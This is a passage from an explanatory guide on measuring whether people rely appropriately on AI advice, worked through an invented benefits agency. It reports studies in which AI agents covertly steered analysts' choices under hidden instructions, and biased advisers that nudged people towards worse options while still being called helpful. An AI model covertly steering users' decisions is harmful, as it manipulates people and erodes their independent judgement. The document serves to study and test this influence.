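The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe three ways researchers classify these combinations: the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. Of the 22 studies in their review, ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The last column of the table gives the agency's results.

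| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance | 100 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 80 |
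| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 320 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 180 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 120 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance | 1,200 |

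The traditional view compares the advice with the final decision and ignores the person's first judgement. Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view to find out whether the advice had changed anything. They leave out the four combinations in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on herself.

The dominance view is about whether the technology's influence made the decision better or worse. Its labels can confuse newcomers. For example, "beneficial over-reliance", which sounds like a contradiction, describes a caseworker who was wrong, received correct advice and took it.

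The views differ most on the 100 cases in which the caseworker independently made the same mistake as the tool. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it matters ethically whether the AI's advice led someone to abandon a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. That is a good reason to count the two kinds of error separately, but an assessment of the human check should still include the 100 cases, because a false demand harms a family just as much when the caseworker made the mistake independently.

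These choices greatly change the headline figure. On the traditional view, caseworkers over-relied in 280 of the 400 cases with wrong advice, or 70%. On the appropriateness view, they over-relied in 180 of the 300 cases where their initial answer was right, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula for overreliance that divides the 180 by all 700 initial disagreements, which gives 26%. Readers of an assessment that reports "26% overreliance" should ask what the 26% is a share of.

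### RAIR, RSR and weight of advice

Schemmer and colleagues measure the appropriateness of reliance with two fractions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which she switched to the right answer:

RAIR = switched to the right answer ÷ (first wrong and advice right) = 320 ÷ 400 = 0.80

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the person was first right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her answer:

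RSR = kept the right answer ÷ (first right and advice wrong) = 120 ÷ 300 = 0.40

Both fractions run from 0 to 1, and neither means much without the other. A caseworker who accepts every recommendation has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while one who ignores the tool has the reverse.

The two fractions also determine whether the pair, meaning the caseworker and the tool together, beats the tool alone. The caseworker adds value each time she keeps a right answer against wrong advice, and loses value each time she rejects right advice. Provided that nothing changes in the cases where she and the tool agree, the pair wins if

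RSR × (cases first right, advice wrong) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases first wrong, advice right)

For the agency, the left side is 0.40 × 300 = 120 and the right side is 0.20 × 400 = 80. The pair therefore gets 40 more cases right than the tool, raising accuracy from 80% to 82%.

RAIR and RSR suit decisions with distinct answers, such as recovering money or leaving the payment alone. When the answer is a number, researchers often use weight of advice, which measures how far a person moved towards the advice as a share of the distance she could have moved:

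weight of advice = |final − first| ÷ |advice − first|

Suppose a caseworker first estimates an overpayment at £400, the tool's estimate is £1,000, and she settles on £700. The weight of advice is her £300 change divided by the £600 gap between the first two estimates, or 0.5. Whenever the final figure lies between those estimates, this formula gives the same result as the measure Rosbach and colleagues used with pathologists.

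Weight of advice doesn't take account of whether the advice was right, and it is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. Because it uses absolute values, it also doesn't show the direction of the change. If the caseworker had reacted against the tool and cut her estimate to £100, the formula would again give 0.5, so an assessor should record which way each estimate moved. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the formula with the numerator and denominator swapped.

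### Whom to test, and with which errors

Most of the evidence on appropriate reliance comes from people who don't do the job in question. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. About half of the studies reported this as a limitation. Seven of the 22 used a simulated AI system.

Crowd workers are cheap and plentiful, and they may be good enough for comparing two screen layouts. But they can't show whether a caseworker would notice that an employer had reported the same wages twice, because they don't know what the records should look like. In the hotel review experiment, people working alone were correct about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who can hardly do a task have little knowledge to help them catch a tool's mistakes.

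The agency should therefore test all its caseworkers, since the enthusiasts who volunteered for the pilot may behave differently from the rest. It should also copy office conditions. At the office pace of 4.8 minutes a case, 50 cases take four hours. If the agency gives everyone a quiet day and 20 minutes a case, it will learn what caseworkers could do with enough time, which is useful, but not what they will do after launch. An override should need the same written reason and supervisor's signature as in real work.

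The agency deliberately places the wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, in the trial. In the office the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, which would give only five wrong recommendations per caseworker, so the agency doubles the rate to 20%. Schemmer and colleagues' system was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time.

The kind of error matters as much as the number. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people might learn to recognise, from random errors, which nobody can pick out. Invented errors may be much easier to spot than real ones. If the agency seeds its trial with demands against people who never received a payment, caseworkers will catch nearly all of them, and the agency will learn little about whether they would catch real errors. It would do better to audit the tool's past output and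 reuse its actual mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. It should also spread many different mistakes across the caseworkers. If all 40 saw the same ten wrong recommendations, the result would depend heavily on which ten the agency chose.

### Whether to ask for a first judgement

RAIR and RSR require a first judgement, and 20 of the 22 reviewed studies asked for one. But asking for one changes the task. Someone who has worked through a file has her own answer to compare with the tool's, whereas in the office she would see the recommendation as soon as she opened the case. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge earlier research suggesting that a first attempt may reduce overreliance. They also suspect that their participants became attached to their first answers, which could explain why so few switched to correct advice.

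The effect may not always be large. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others saw it only after making their own. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Still, until it has evidence to the contrary, the agency should assume that its trial overstates how well the caseworkers perform.

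One way to get that evidence is to show a second group the recommendation from the start. The agency could not calculate RAIR or RSR for these caseworkers, but it could count how many wrong recommendations they rejected and how many right ones they accepted, and compare both counts with the first group's. It could also collect first judgements weeks earlier, as Rosbach and colleagues did, though people don't always give the same answer twice.

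### Establishing the right answer

Every figure so far depends on the agency knowing which recommendations were wrong. This was easy in the hotel review experiment, because researchers had asked people to write the fake reviews. An agency can't be as sure about a benefits file. *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) describes three ways the recorded outcome can differ from what a decision-maker cares about.

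The record may be a poor measure of what the evaluator wants to know. A child welfare tool in Allegheny County, in the United States, predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, as a stand-in for abuse or neglect. Social workers sometimes overrode it because they were judging whether the child was in danger now. An evaluator who treated the foster care record as the truth could score a sound override as underreliance. The agency would make the same mistake if it treated every repaid debt as a real overpayment, since some families pay money they don't owe.

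Past decisions can also alter the outcome. If a social worker opens an investigation and the family gets help, the abuse may never happen, and the case will look in the record as if it had always been low-risk. The third problem, selective labels, arises because some outcomes are visible only after a particular decision. A bank sees defaults only on loans it has granted. Similarly, the agency knows hardly anything about payments that nobody questioned.

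Even a few faulty labels can change the results. Suppose that in 30 of the 80 cases where caseworkers apparently rejected right advice, the file was mislabelled and the caseworker was correct. Those cases should count as right answers kept despite wrong advice. Correcting the labels raises RSR from 0.40 to 150 ÷ 330, or 0.45, and RAIR from 0.80 to 320 ÷ 370, or 0.86. Corrections would instead lower both ratios if some of the 320 apparent corrections by caseworkers were cases in which they gave up a right answer.

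Guerdan and colleagues worry that if an evaluation wrongly finds that staff underrely on a tool, managers may press them to follow it. To reduce this risk, the agency can have two experienced officials decide each trial file independently, without seeing the recommendation and with evidence the tool didn't use, such as bank statements and a call to the claimant. If they can't agree on a file, the agency should leave it out of the trial and report how many files it left out.

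### From the trial to the office

The 82% is a result for a tool that is wrong in one case out of five. To estimate what will happen in the office, the agency has to separate the cases by whether the advice was right. When it was right, the final decision was right in 1,520 of 1,600 cases, or 95%. When it was wrong, the final decision was right in 120 of 400, or 30%. The agency can then weight these two rates by how often the tool is right and wrong in real work:

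0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%

In the office, the tool alone would score 90%. Caseworkers using the tool would score 88.5%, although they beat the tool in the trial and respond to right and wrong advice exactly as they did then. The tool is wrong less often in the office than in the trial, so they have fewer mistakes to catch and more right recommendations to overturn. Out of 10,000 recommendations a month, they would stop 300 of the 1,000 wrong ones and overturn 450 of the 9,000 right ones. At these rates, caseworkers using the tool do better than the tool alone only if it is wrong in more than one case out of seven.

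This result alone doesn't justify removing the caseworkers, because accuracy gives a false demand and a missed overpayment equal weight, and the agency may not. If most of the 300 rescues stopped false demands and most of the 450 losses left debts uncollected, the review could still be worth having. The agency should report the two kinds of error separately.

The calculation also assumes that people catch the same share of errors when errors become rarer, and they may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people tended to over-rely on highly skilled AI agents and under-rely on less skilled ones. Caseworkers have more reason to stay alert when one recommendation in five is wrong than when one in ten is, so the true catch rate may be below 30%. The decline might not show up in average accuracy, since the pair's score would rise from 88.5% to 90%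 if the caseworkers accepted everything.

### How certain the figures are

The gap between 88.5% and 90% is small, and the agency needs to know whether it could be due to chance. A simple calculation that treats the 2,000 decisions as independent gives the 88.5% a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, or a 95% confidence interval of 87.4% to 89.6%. The pair would then look clearly worse than the tool.

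But the decisions aren't independent, because they come from only 40 people. One caseworker checks everything and another approves almost everything, so 50 decisions by one person reveal less about caseworkers in general than one decision from each of 50 people. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

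Here m is the number of decisions per person, and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9 for the 40 right recommendations each caseworker saw, and 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 for the 10 wrong ones. The margin around 88.5% then doubles to about 2.2 points, giving a range of 86.3% to 90.7%. That range includes the tool's 90%, so the pair's apparent disadvantage may be noise.

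The catch rate's margin grows from 4.5 points to 6.2, which gives a range of about 24% to 36%. Even at the top of that range, nearly two thirds of wrong recommendations would get through, and the agency will have to weigh that in deciding whether to launch.

Instead of guessing ρ, the agency can calculate the weighted score separately for each caseworker and see how much the 40 scores vary. These 40 people are its whole current staff, but the agency wants an estimate that will also hold for their replacements. If it needs more precision, testing more people helps more than giving the same people more files. Doubling the number of files each caseworker reviews would reduce the margin on the catch rate from 6.2 points to 5.4, while doubling the number of caseworkers, perhaps by borrowing some from another office, would reduce it to 4.4.

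Sample size also limits how well the trial can measure unequal treatment. If half of the 400 wrong recommendations concern claimants from a minority, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' catch rates is roughly ten percentage points. The trial would probably detect a gap of 30 points but could easily miss one of five.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

The caseworkers gave up 180 of 300 right answers when the tool contradicted them. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to inferring overreliance from this kind of result. In many experiments, people with an AI system do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have accepted more of its advice. Yet by the usual definition, much of their loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have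 accepted less.

Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by separating how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree (the level of reliance) from how well the person chooses when to follow it (discrimination). They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. A person over-relies if they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. If they follow it equally often but in the wrong cases, the problem is discrimination.

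Guo and colleagues first calculate the best score anyone could reach by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. They then calculate the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The difference between these two scores is the reliance loss, and the difference between the second score and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain over whichever does better alone, the person or the AI.

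Suppose the files in the agency's trial always contain enough evidence to show whether the tool or the caseworker is right. The ideal caseworker would follow the tool in the 400 disagreements where it was right and reject its advice in the other 300, for a rate of 57%. The real caseworkers followed it 71% of the time. The table shows the resulting loss, before the final division.

| | Trial (tool wrong in 20%) | Office (tool wrong in 10%) |
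|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 80% | 90% |
| Best possible score | 95% | 97.5% |
| Best score at the caseworkers' level of reliance | 90% | 97.5% |
| Caseworkers' actual or expected score | 82% | 88.5% |
| Reliance loss | 5 points | 0 points |
| Discrimination loss | 8 points | 9 points |

In the trial, caseworkers lose five points by following the tool too often and eight by following it in the wrong cases. At the office's error rate, the first loss would disappear because they would follow the tool as often as it was right. Out of 10,000 cases, they would disagree with the tool in 3,000. It would be right in 2,250 of those, and they would follow it in 2,250. But they would still follow 450 wrong recommendations and reject 450 right ones.

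If the agency told its caseworkers to be more sceptical, they would probably reject more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice. They need a better way to tell which recommendations are wrong, and the agency's second trial will test safeguards meant to help them do this. The size of the loss depends on the assumption about the evidence. If some errors can't be found in the file, the best possible score is lower, and caseworkers' apparent difficulty in telling correct advice from incorrect advice is partly due to missing information.

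Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used law school admission questions. Bansal's team had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted too much advice, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. Another experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can improve on each other, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting them.

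RAIR and RSR withstand this objection better than a single overreliance rate, as long as the assessor compares the two measures. The agency's caseworkers switched to the tool's answer in 80% of the cases where they should have and in 60% of those where they shouldn't have. The 20-point difference shows that they can tell good advice from bad to some extent. In the hotel review experiment, the group without highlighting had an RSR of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But that group switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time. Someone who kept her first answer seven times out of ten, without considering the advice, would have produced almost the same figures.

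Guo and colleagues estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling individual decisions. An agency that borrows their method should instead resample caseworkers, keeping each caseworker's decisions together, because of the grouping described above.

### Clinicians who changed their minds too little

The agency's invented caseworkers give up correct judgements too easily, but real professionals can make the opposite mistake. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) combines four studies of clinicians using AI advice to diagnose from knee scans, heart traces, spinal X-rays and endoscopy videos. It reports 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the numbers it gives for the individual studies add up to 314 people. In all four studies, the clinicians gave a first judgement. In three of them, the researchers simulated the AI and set its accuracy at 70% or 80%.

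The final diagnosis matched the AI's in 79% of cases. To see what lay behind this figure, Campagner and colleagues measured automation bias and self-anchoring. Automation bias compares the odds that a clinician gives up a right answer after wrong advice with the odds that she keeps it. Self-anchoring compares the odds that a clinician whose first answer was wrong rejects right advice with the odds that she takes it. A value well above 1 on either measure indicates a problem.

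| | Automation bias | Self-anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| X-ray | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Heart traces | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee scans | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| All four studies | 0.19 | 2.00 |
| The invented agency | 1.55 | 0.22 |

Overall, when the AI was wrong, clinicians kept their own right answer roughly five times as often as they abandoned it. When the AI correctly contradicted a wrong answer, they rejected the correction about twice as often as they accepted it. The radiologists reading knee scans rarely followed wrong advice, but they also ignored most of the right advice. That may have been reasonable, since they were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI was right 80% of the time.

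Making a first judgement may also explain part of the result, since people may be reluctant to abandon a diagnosis they have just committed to. The overall figures mostly reflect endoscopy, which accounted for 274 of the clinicians and about 12,000 of the paired assessments.

Campagner and colleagues prefer their odds to RAIR and RSR, which use only some of the cases and so tend to have wide margins of error. Their odds are probably only slightly more precise. The formula includes the total number of cases, but the evidence of overreliance still comes mainly from cases in which the clinician was right before seeing wrong advice.

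They also propose a single score, appropriate influence, that measures whether people respond to advice better than chance would predict. The clinicians' accuracy improved with the AI in all four studies, though only slightly for knee scans. Even so, the overall score was −0.05, slightly worse than chance, with 79% agreement. On the X-rays, the odds of a right answer doubled, but the score was −0.22. Part of the reason is that the score takes account of confidence, so it falls when a clinician who was right sees the AI agree but feels no more certain. An assessor who reports this score should give the eight counts beside it, so that readers can see whether anyone's decision got worse.

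## Testing influence when there is no single right answer

RAIR, RSR and other error-based measures require someone to know the right answer, and some decisions don't have a single one. Suppose a family owes the invented agency £1,200, and the rules let a caseworker recover it over one year or three. One year clears the debt sooner, but three years leaves the family more to live on each month. Two experienced officials could disagree about which to choose without either making a mistake.

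Suppose the caseworker first prefers three years, the tool recommends one, and she switches. An evaluator who favours quick recovery would count this as appropriate reliance, and one who favours small deductions would count it as overreliance, so the score would depend on the evaluator's preference. The agreement rate doesn't measure the tool's influence either, because a caseworker who agrees with the tool may already have wanted the same thing.

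An evaluator can still find out whether the tool changed the decision, by setting its preference, or lean, at random. A coin flip decides whether the tool argues for one year or three. The coin has no connection with the family's circumstances or the caseworker's opinions, so apart from chance, any difference between the two sets of decisions comes from the tool:

effect of the lean = share choosing A when the tool favours A − share choosing A when the tool favours B

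The effect is zero if the tool has no influence and 100 percentage points if people always follow it.

This comparison is also useful when a right answer exists. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of right choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. An evaluator who tested only the first chatbot would have missed how readily people would follow a chatbot's advice to choose the worse fund. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less.

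### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In October 2026 Anthropic published a trial of this kind, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts trained in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to assess an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that writes and runs the code for an analysis, and then recommended whether the cooperative should roll the service out or discontinue it.

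The analysts had to make four choices on the way to the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time between farms that enrolled and farms that did not | Compare the farms' results directly, with statistical adjustments |
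| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity. According to a Chinese report on the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each of the analyst's four choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. Reasonable choices could therefore put the estimate above or below the board's threshold.

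A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent to make an honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to abandon the option if the data clearly counted against it. The analysts did not know that the agent was favouring an option, and none guessed, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) on the German site KIberblick.

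On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With an even split between the two leans, the effect is twice the agreement rate minus 100, or 72 percentage points. The table shows the four effects the researchers had registered as their main questions. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the lean had no effect.

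| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Switching after having already taken a side | 53 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Making a recommendation at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent opposed them. A few also switched when it agreed with them, so the effect is 53 points rather than 60. These figures come from a minority of the decisions, because in 77% of them the agent had stated its preference before the analyst took a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion by then, since in 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seems to have given analysts an opinion more often than it changed one they already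 held.

A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the true effect on the final recommendation, measured at 17 points, could be anywhere from about zero to 35 points. The agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Four leans make sixteen combinations, which is a lot for 50 people, so another trial should check the 82% figure.

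Something similar could happen at the invented agency. Suppose the tool averages a claimant's irregular earnings over three months and finds an overpayment, but a twelve-month average, which the rules also allow, would find none. A caseworker may then decide entirely for herself whether to recover the money, but she faces that decision only because the tool used the shorter period. An evaluator who looks for influence only in the final decision could miss this.

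### What the analysts wrote afterwards

When the researchers asked the analysts after the task to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the lean every time were as confident in their recommendations as the rest.

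The evidence is too weak to conclude that the analysts didn't notice the agent's influence, despite KIberblick's headline to that effect. People explaining why they chose a statistical method normally give reasons for it without adding who first suggested those reasons. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, a caseworker's written reasons may not show how far the tool determined them.

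Asking users whether the tool was helpful won't reveal its influence either. A blog post, Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people, some of whom consulted AI advisers designed to covertly promote a worse option. In financial decisions, these advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points. Yet 87% of participants called one version of the biased adviser helpful, and 79% said the same of the other.

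### Limits of the trial, and the better analyses

The hidden instructions gave the agent a firmer preference than it might have had otherwise, so the 72 points may overstate its influence in ordinary use. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. A caseworker who has set repayment periods for fifteen years may have firmer opinions. However, a second Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reported that none of experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. A trial of only 50 people could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

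The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration makes it harder to look at the data and then choose the analysis with the most striking result, but registering late gives less protection. This matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is a reason for more caution about the recommendation result, where a slightly different analysis might have moved the p-value to the other side of 0.05.

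The agent may also have helped the analysts a lot. IT之家 reports serious flaws of method or coding in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But according to 新智元, 11 of the 61 people recruited chose to work without AI, rather than being assigned to. The comparison is therefore between about three flawed analyses out of 50 with the agent and six out of 11 without it. Chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, but the people who declined the agent may have differed from the others in skill or working habits.

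Another study of professionals, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), points the other way. Its 20 participants used the same agent for a data science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more expertise tended to break the task into parts and scrutinise the agent's output, and they finished less. The study did not randomise how much people delegated, so this comparison has a similar weakness.

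An agent can produce work with fewer flaws than an analyst's and still strongly influence the judgements in it. For example, it might write cleaner code but also choose which farms the analysis covers. An organisation may be happy for the agent to write the code and still want to choose the farms itself.

### When everyone has the same adviser

One caseworker who follows the tool on a choice between two defensible options may do no harm, but the risk is greater when many people follow the same tool. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn of false consensus, in which teams appear to confirm one another's judgement when they have only followed the same model's defaults.

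Suppose three government departments separately choose between two methods, and without AI each would be equally likely to pick either. All three would agree 25% of the time. Now suppose they use the same model, which always recommends the same method, and each department follows it 86% of the time. All three will agree about 64% of the time, nearly always on the model's choice. A minister who sees three departments reach the same conclusion may think the evidence is strong, even though the departments have hardly tested it independently.

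The researchers also ran the agent without any assigned lean, and it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five independent coin flips would produce any given combination about 3% of the time. Even without an assigned lean, the agent therefore strongly favored particular options on this task, though it might have argued for them less insistently.

Models are less uniform on some other tasks. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and six hypotheses to test. The agents' choices of measures differed substantially, such as whether to count trading volume in dollars or in shares. Even so, two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, showed stable differences in method. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also found a wide spread of results across three datasets, often wide enough to reverse whether an analysis supported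 the hypothesis. However, that study deliberately varied the model and the wording of the request. Departments that use one model with one standard prompt have fewer sources of variation.

The wording of a request can influence which answer a tool favours, though not consistently. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed whether an exposure caused a disease, under a framing that either matched or contradicted prior expectations. For one model, the rate at which agents reached a given conclusion differed by 88 percentage points between the framings. The gap fell to 72 points when the request specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified the variables measured after the exposure. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that giving two agents an anti-immigration belief barely changed their estimates, whereas human researchers'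 estimates varied with their own beliefs. A deployer can't deduce its tool's defaults from studies like these, so it has to run the tool repeatedly on its own cases and count how often it reaches each conclusion.

Uniform decisions can also be good. Two families with the same debt and income have reason to complain if one gets three years to repay and the other gets one. But if the agency wants uniform repayment periods, its managers can choose the rule, publish it and defend it. A default that comes with the tool produces the same uniformity without anyone having decided that the rule is good.

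### Running the test at the agency

The agency should first list the choices its rules leave open, such as the repayment period and the number of months over which to average earnings. It should keep only the choices that make a real difference to the family and for which two experienced officials agree that both options are defensible. It can then run the unmodified tool many times on a sample of old files to see which options it recommends most often.

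For each trial file, someone then writes the best case for each option, in the same format and at about the same length. Both cases must be truthful, and both options must be lawful. If one case is much better written, the trial will partly measure the quality of the writing. Prepared texts are enough for a tool that issues a one-page recommendation, but a chatbot needs hidden instructions like those in the Anthropic trial because caseworkers will ask it questions.

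Suppose 40 caseworkers each set the repayment period in 12 files. For each caseworker, the agency randomly picks four files in which the tool recommends three years, four in which it recommends one year, and four in which it makes no recommendation. Each group contains 160 decisions.

| The tool's recommendation | Decisions for three years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 112 of 160 | 70% |
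| None | 88 of 160 | 55% |
| One year | 64 of 160 | 40% |

The effect of the lean is 70 − 40, or 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points by a simple calculation. Each caseworker sees both leans, so a general preference for long repayment periods raises both shares and mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. As in the earlier trial, the agency should also check how much the result varies between caseworkers.

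The files without a recommendation help the agency predict what will happen after launch. If the unmodified tool almost always recommends three years, the share of families who get three years to repay will rise from 55% to about 70%. In 1,000 such decisions, about 150 families would repay more slowly because of a default that nobody at the agency chose.

A drawback of this design is that the tool will look erratic if it recommends one year for one family and three for a very similar family, and caseworkers may stop taking it seriously. The agency can use files that differ enough to hide the pattern, or keep the tool's lean fixed for each caseworker. A fixed lean means comparing different caseworkers with each other, so the agency would need many more of them for the same precision.

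After the last file, and before anyone reveals the test's design, each caseworker explains a few of her decisions in writing. The agency should ask what decided each case, which alternative she considered and whether anything in the recommendation changed her mind. It could end with Turner's standard for his own analyses and ask how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. Assessors can then compare her account with the group results. They can't say whether the tool caused any single decision, because nobody knows what she would have done with the same file if the recommendation had leaned the other way.

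The debriefing matters because the trial depends on concealment. Beforehand, the agency should tell caseworkers that some recommendations will be experimental, without saying which. Afterwards, it should explain the leans and give each caseworker her own results. Managers should not use these results for discipline, because a caseworker who followed the tool chose something the rules allow and may have found the argument convincing.

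How large an effect is acceptable depends on the decision. A thirty-point effect might be harmless for a choice that hardly affects families but serious for a judgement about hardship that the law expects an official to make. KIberblick reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues want organisations to identify which decisions need a person's own judgement and set aside time for it. The agency should do this before it sees the results, because otherwise it may be tempted to dismiss the decisions the tool influences most as unimportant.

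### Measuring influence on written reasons

Caseworkers also write summaries, letters and reasons, where the tool can influence the text without changing the decision. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) tested several ways to measure this influence. The 47 participants read a short story and completed an analytical and a creative writing task, one with an AI suggestion and one without.

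The simplest measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. If the tool's summary has 80 distinct words, the caseworker's reasons have 60, and 20 appear in both, the similarity is 20 ÷ (80 + 60 − 20), or 0.17. The other measures compare grammatical structure, overall meaning and sentiment.

Two people who write about the same story will use some of the same words anyway. To get a baseline for this overlap, Welzel and Vincent also compared the unassisted texts with the suggestion, which their writers had never seen.

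| Similarity to the AI suggestion | Writers who had not seen it | Writers who had seen it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

The baseline is necessary because people who had never seen the suggestion still scored 0.642 for similarity in meaning. Without that figure, a score of 0.676 might be mistaken for heavy borrowing. The differences are small, and Welzel and Vincent treat all their tests as exploratory.

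Most of the effect came from the analytical task, in which the AI gave a complete answer. In the creative task, it gave only key points and a proposed structure, and just one of the four measures rose significantly. Welzel and Vincent suggest that outlines may leave writers more freedom than finished answers. That is plausible, but the task and the form of help changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

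The agency could use its three groups of files in the same way. Among caseworkers who chose three years, it can check whether those who read the tool's argument for three years gave reasons closer to that argument than those who read no recommendation. The comparison is rough, because the tool also influences who chooses three years.

Similarity scores are a poor measure of whether two texts agree. "The family owes money" and "The family owes no money" have a Jaccard similarity of 0.8. A caseworker's text can also score low when she adopts the tool's whole argument in her own words. Of the 37 participants who said they had used the suggestion, 22 mentioned taking direction from it and only 10 mentioned wording.

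A high similarity score doesn't prove overreliance either. A caseworker may check a sentence against the payment records, find it accurate and copy it to save time. Welzel and Vincent call the overlap "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for cases where someone has demonstrated harm. They also built an editor that shows writers their similarity scores as bars while they type, and tried it with four students. One described trying to make the bars go down. If the agency set a similarity target, caseworkers could meet it by rewording the tool's sentences without thinking any harder about the case.

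## Choosing safeguards and testing whether they work

In the invented agency's first trial, when the tool contradicted caseworkers, they followed its advice 80% of the time if it was right and 60% of the time if it was wrong. A useful safeguard widens that gap. A safeguard that only makes people more doubtful can do harm, because most of the tool's advice is right. Suppose a stern warning lowered both rates by ten points. In the office, caseworkers would reject 375 wrong recommendations a month instead of 300, but they would also reject 675 right ones instead of 450. Total errors would rise from 1,150 to 1,300 a month.

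### Explanations

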